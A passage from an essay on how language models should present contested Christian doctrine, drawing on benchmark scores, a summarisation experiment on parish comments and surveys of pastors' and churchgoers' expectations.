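| Comparing traditions | 89.8 | 92.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Within one tradition | 87.8 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| Shared creeds | 84.5 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 84.8 |
| Pastoral care | 85.7 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 88.6 |

Chao concludes that comparison helps when the question is about how traditions differ. The scores support this only when the baseline is a model with no instructions. Among models that already had guidance, adding the instruction to compare did not change scores on comparative questions and lowered them on the other three types. A trial of the seven steps should therefore use a well-instructed model as its baseline. It should also hold answer length constant, because a longer answer has room for more views whatever method produced it.

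The judges also found 54 invented claims about sources among the 2,198 answers in the comparison condition, where this was the most common failure. The seven steps require even more detail about more parties, so they might make the problem worse. Giving the model catechisms, confessions and dialogue reports would probably help.

The judges were three language models, which is a serious limitation. As a check, Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers, including a Southern Baptist, a Catholic and an Orthodox Christian. These simulated reviewers nearly always gave lower scores than the judges, with the widest gap, about 12 points, on comparison. They also reported flattened disagreement 177 times where the judges had not. Because one model played all five, the check cannot show whether the answers that scored above 90 would satisfy the real people they describe. To find out, Chao plans to recruit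 ministers, theologians or chaplains as reviewers.

### Who has agreed to a model's answer?

When a model writes "Lutherans and Catholics agree", the sentence can look as official as a joint text that the churches have signed, but only the signed text commits them to anything.

Freitas and Marcondes (2026), in *Ecclesial Discernment in the Era of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, develop this objection for the Catholic Church, where dioceses now collect many written comments from their members. They contrast two kinds of convergence. In reception, a community takes a teaching into its prayer and practice, perhaps after years of conflict, and comes to recognise it as its own. A language model converges on wording that is probable given its training. Both processes may produce similar sentences, so a reader of a polished summary may think the community has already made up its mind.

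They also ran a small experiment with ten fictional comments about parish life. Seven were about matters such as overworked priests and dull homilies. The other three came from a deaf person, a migrant and a homeless person who felt excluded. These three comments were 30% of the material but took up only about 14% of the text in summaries by two Gemini models. The summaries left out that the migrant had stopped going to Mass and mentioned only language barriers and a lack of hospitality.

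The percentage is weak evidence, because there were only ten comments and three related ones may need fewer words than seven varied ones. The missing detail is stronger evidence, because it was the reason the comment mattered to the church.

Freitas and Marcondes's results suggest that prompts can change what a model emphasises. When the three comments came first, the models made exclusion the main theme of the summary, and a prompt that focused on suffering had a similar effect. This evidence weakens their argument that prompts can do little about the pull towards the statistical centre because it comes from the models' design. The results are encouraging for a procedure that works through instructions, but they also mean that the order of the parties can change an answer. The drafters of the Joint Declaration varied the order from topic to topic, and a model could do the same.

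The two researchers accept models summarising positions, but not settling doctrinal disputes. Most of the seven steps stay within that limit. Steps 3 and 6 come closest to exceeding it, and careful wording helps with both. An answer should use wording such as "Lutherans and Catholics declared together in 1999" only for an agreement the churches have actually made. "Both churches teach" suits an overlap that a model has found in their texts, which neither church may ever have discussed. When describing how deep a difference goes, a model can report that "the Catholic Church does not normally give communion to Protestants", but saying "this difference no longer matters" would be giving a verdict.

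Freitas and Marcondes also suggest asking a model for the five comments that differ most from the consensus. In step 7, the model could do something similar by looking for Baptists who would object to the Baptist paragraph it has drafted.

People can also decide for themselves what they agree on and use a model to draft it. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders produced joint statements this way. A model extracted ideas from statements that had drawn support across the groups and wrote clearer versions, keeping the participants' own phrases where it could. Local language experts then checked the drafts, and the process continued until a group with members from all sides considered them fair. Because participants approved the statements, they have an authority that a model's answer to a stranger lacks.

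Labels will not prevent every misunderstanding. Daniel Copeland of the research firm Barna, quoted in Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*, says a "meaningful share" of Christians find AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's. These readers may treat even a carefully attributed answer as a ruling.

### When balance misleads

If someone asks how old the universe is, a model should say about 13.8 billion years. Presenting the concerns of young-earth creationists alongside those of astronomers would make the two views look like different ways of explaining a shared truth. If the person asks what Christians believe about the age of the universe, all seven steps apply, and the answer should include both creationists and the many churches that accept the scientific estimate.

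Step 1 is therefore not neutral. Young-earth creationists often argue that the evidence, properly understood, supports them, so a model that treats the matter as settled takes a side against them. It has to, because otherwise it would misinform everyone else. The model can still explain how astronomers reached the figure, so that readers see why it treats this question differently from the one about communion.

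Some questions fall in between, such as whether the first Christians baptised infants. This is a historical question, but the surviving evidence is thin, and historians who examine the same texts disagree. A model should describe the evidence and say that it does not settle the question before explaining how Baptists and Catholics interpret it.

Questions about what a religion teaches can also have factual answers. One of Chao's examples is whether the Trinity is a core Christian belief or just one interpretation. Nearly all churches have treated it as essential since the fourth century, so presenting it as one option among many would mislead. In FMG-BENCH, scores on creedal questions fell by more than three points when models were given the instruction to compare. But in scoring answers, Chao also expects models to defend the creeds, not just report them. A model answering the general public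 could say that almost all churches consider the Trinity essential, and that Jehovah's Witnesses and Latter-day Saints reject the traditional doctrine and still call themselves Christians.

### Long answers, and readers who want one view

The rewritten answer about communion has about 480 words, compared with 44 for the generic one. Many people won't read that much. The signatories of the Joint Declaration faced a similar problem after decades of long reports, and wanted a summary with "the necessary accuracy and brevity". A model could give a short version first and offer the rest:

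> Catholics and Orthodox say yes. Lutherans say the bread is Christ's body but remains bread. Reformed Christians say no, but believe the Holy Spirit unites them with Christ as they eat. Many Baptists say no and regard the bread as a symbol. This difference is one reason Catholics and Protestants do not normally share communion, though many Lutheran and Reformed churches share it with each other.

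The short version is only 25 words longer than the generic answer. It leaves out the common ground, the concerns and denials, and the dissent within each church, but keeps the names of the parties, what each believes, and how much the difference matters. These are probably the parts to keep when space is short, because a reader who has them can ask about the rest.

Surveys give some idea of what readers want. Barna's *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation* reports what 442 American Protestant pastors and 1,514 American adults thought AI should do where theological interpretations differ. Barna surveyed them in late 2025 and released the findings on 25 August 2026, according to Religion Unplugged's *Most Pastors Wary Of AI To Interpret Scripture, But Still Use Technology*. The table also includes figures from Mbah's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds*, a Christian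 Today report of 26 November.

| What AI should do | Pastors | Practising Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main interpretations without choosing one | 60% | 26% |
| Say which interpretation is best or correct | 10% | 26% |
| Give only the most widely accepted interpretation | 5% | 20% |
| Not interpret such questions at all | 9% | 19% |

Few pastors want AI to avoid hard theological questions, even though 94% worry that it will misinterpret scripture. When asked how AI should handle its own uncertainty, only 5% said that it should not answer questions about contested passages, while 32% wanted it to cite scholarly disagreement and name the sources. That preference supports taking each explication from a document that the reader can look up.

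Practising Christians are much more divided. As many want a verdict as want a neutral comparison, and a fifth want only the most widely accepted view, which would leave out every minority tradition. The seven steps would suit most of the pastors but disappoint many people in their congregations. Barna surveyed no Catholic priests or Orthodox clergy, who might expect a model to give their church's teaching where it has one. The survey also didn't ask whether people want to know how serious a disagreement is.

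Someone who asks for a verdict may want to know what their own church teaches, which a model can explain without choosing between churches. If a Catholic preparing for first communion asks what happens to the bread, the model should explain Catholic teaching and doesn't need to add four other views. The FMG-BENCH scores are consistent with this. On questions within one tradition, models did best when they had the user's preferences, and worse when they also had to compare. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) proposes letting a user ask for another denomination's reading, which the system would then give as a second, clearly labelled standpoint. With a label such as "Catholic teaching", readers know that they have one view and can ask for another.

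Some developers build systems for a single tradition. Raza Merchant created hyder.ai, a chatbot for Shia Muslims, because general models often lacked the context to answer their questions accurately. Merchant told Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, that the chatbot is designed to show where scholars legitimately differ and whose position it is giving. This is close to step 7, but within one tradition. The sociologist Christopher Helland, whom Brown also interviewed, raises the question of authority, since whoever trains such a system shapes how its users understand their faith. A Shia user may get fuller answers from hyder.ai than from a general model, but has to trust its developers' choice of scholars.

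Sometimes comparing traditions is the wrong response. In another of Chao's examples, a person's spouse cites their church's teaching on submission as a reason to stay in a situation that feels unsafe. The person first needs to hear that they should get somewhere safe and who can help them do it, even though churches disagree about what the Bible says on marriage and a model could set out their positions accurately and in full.
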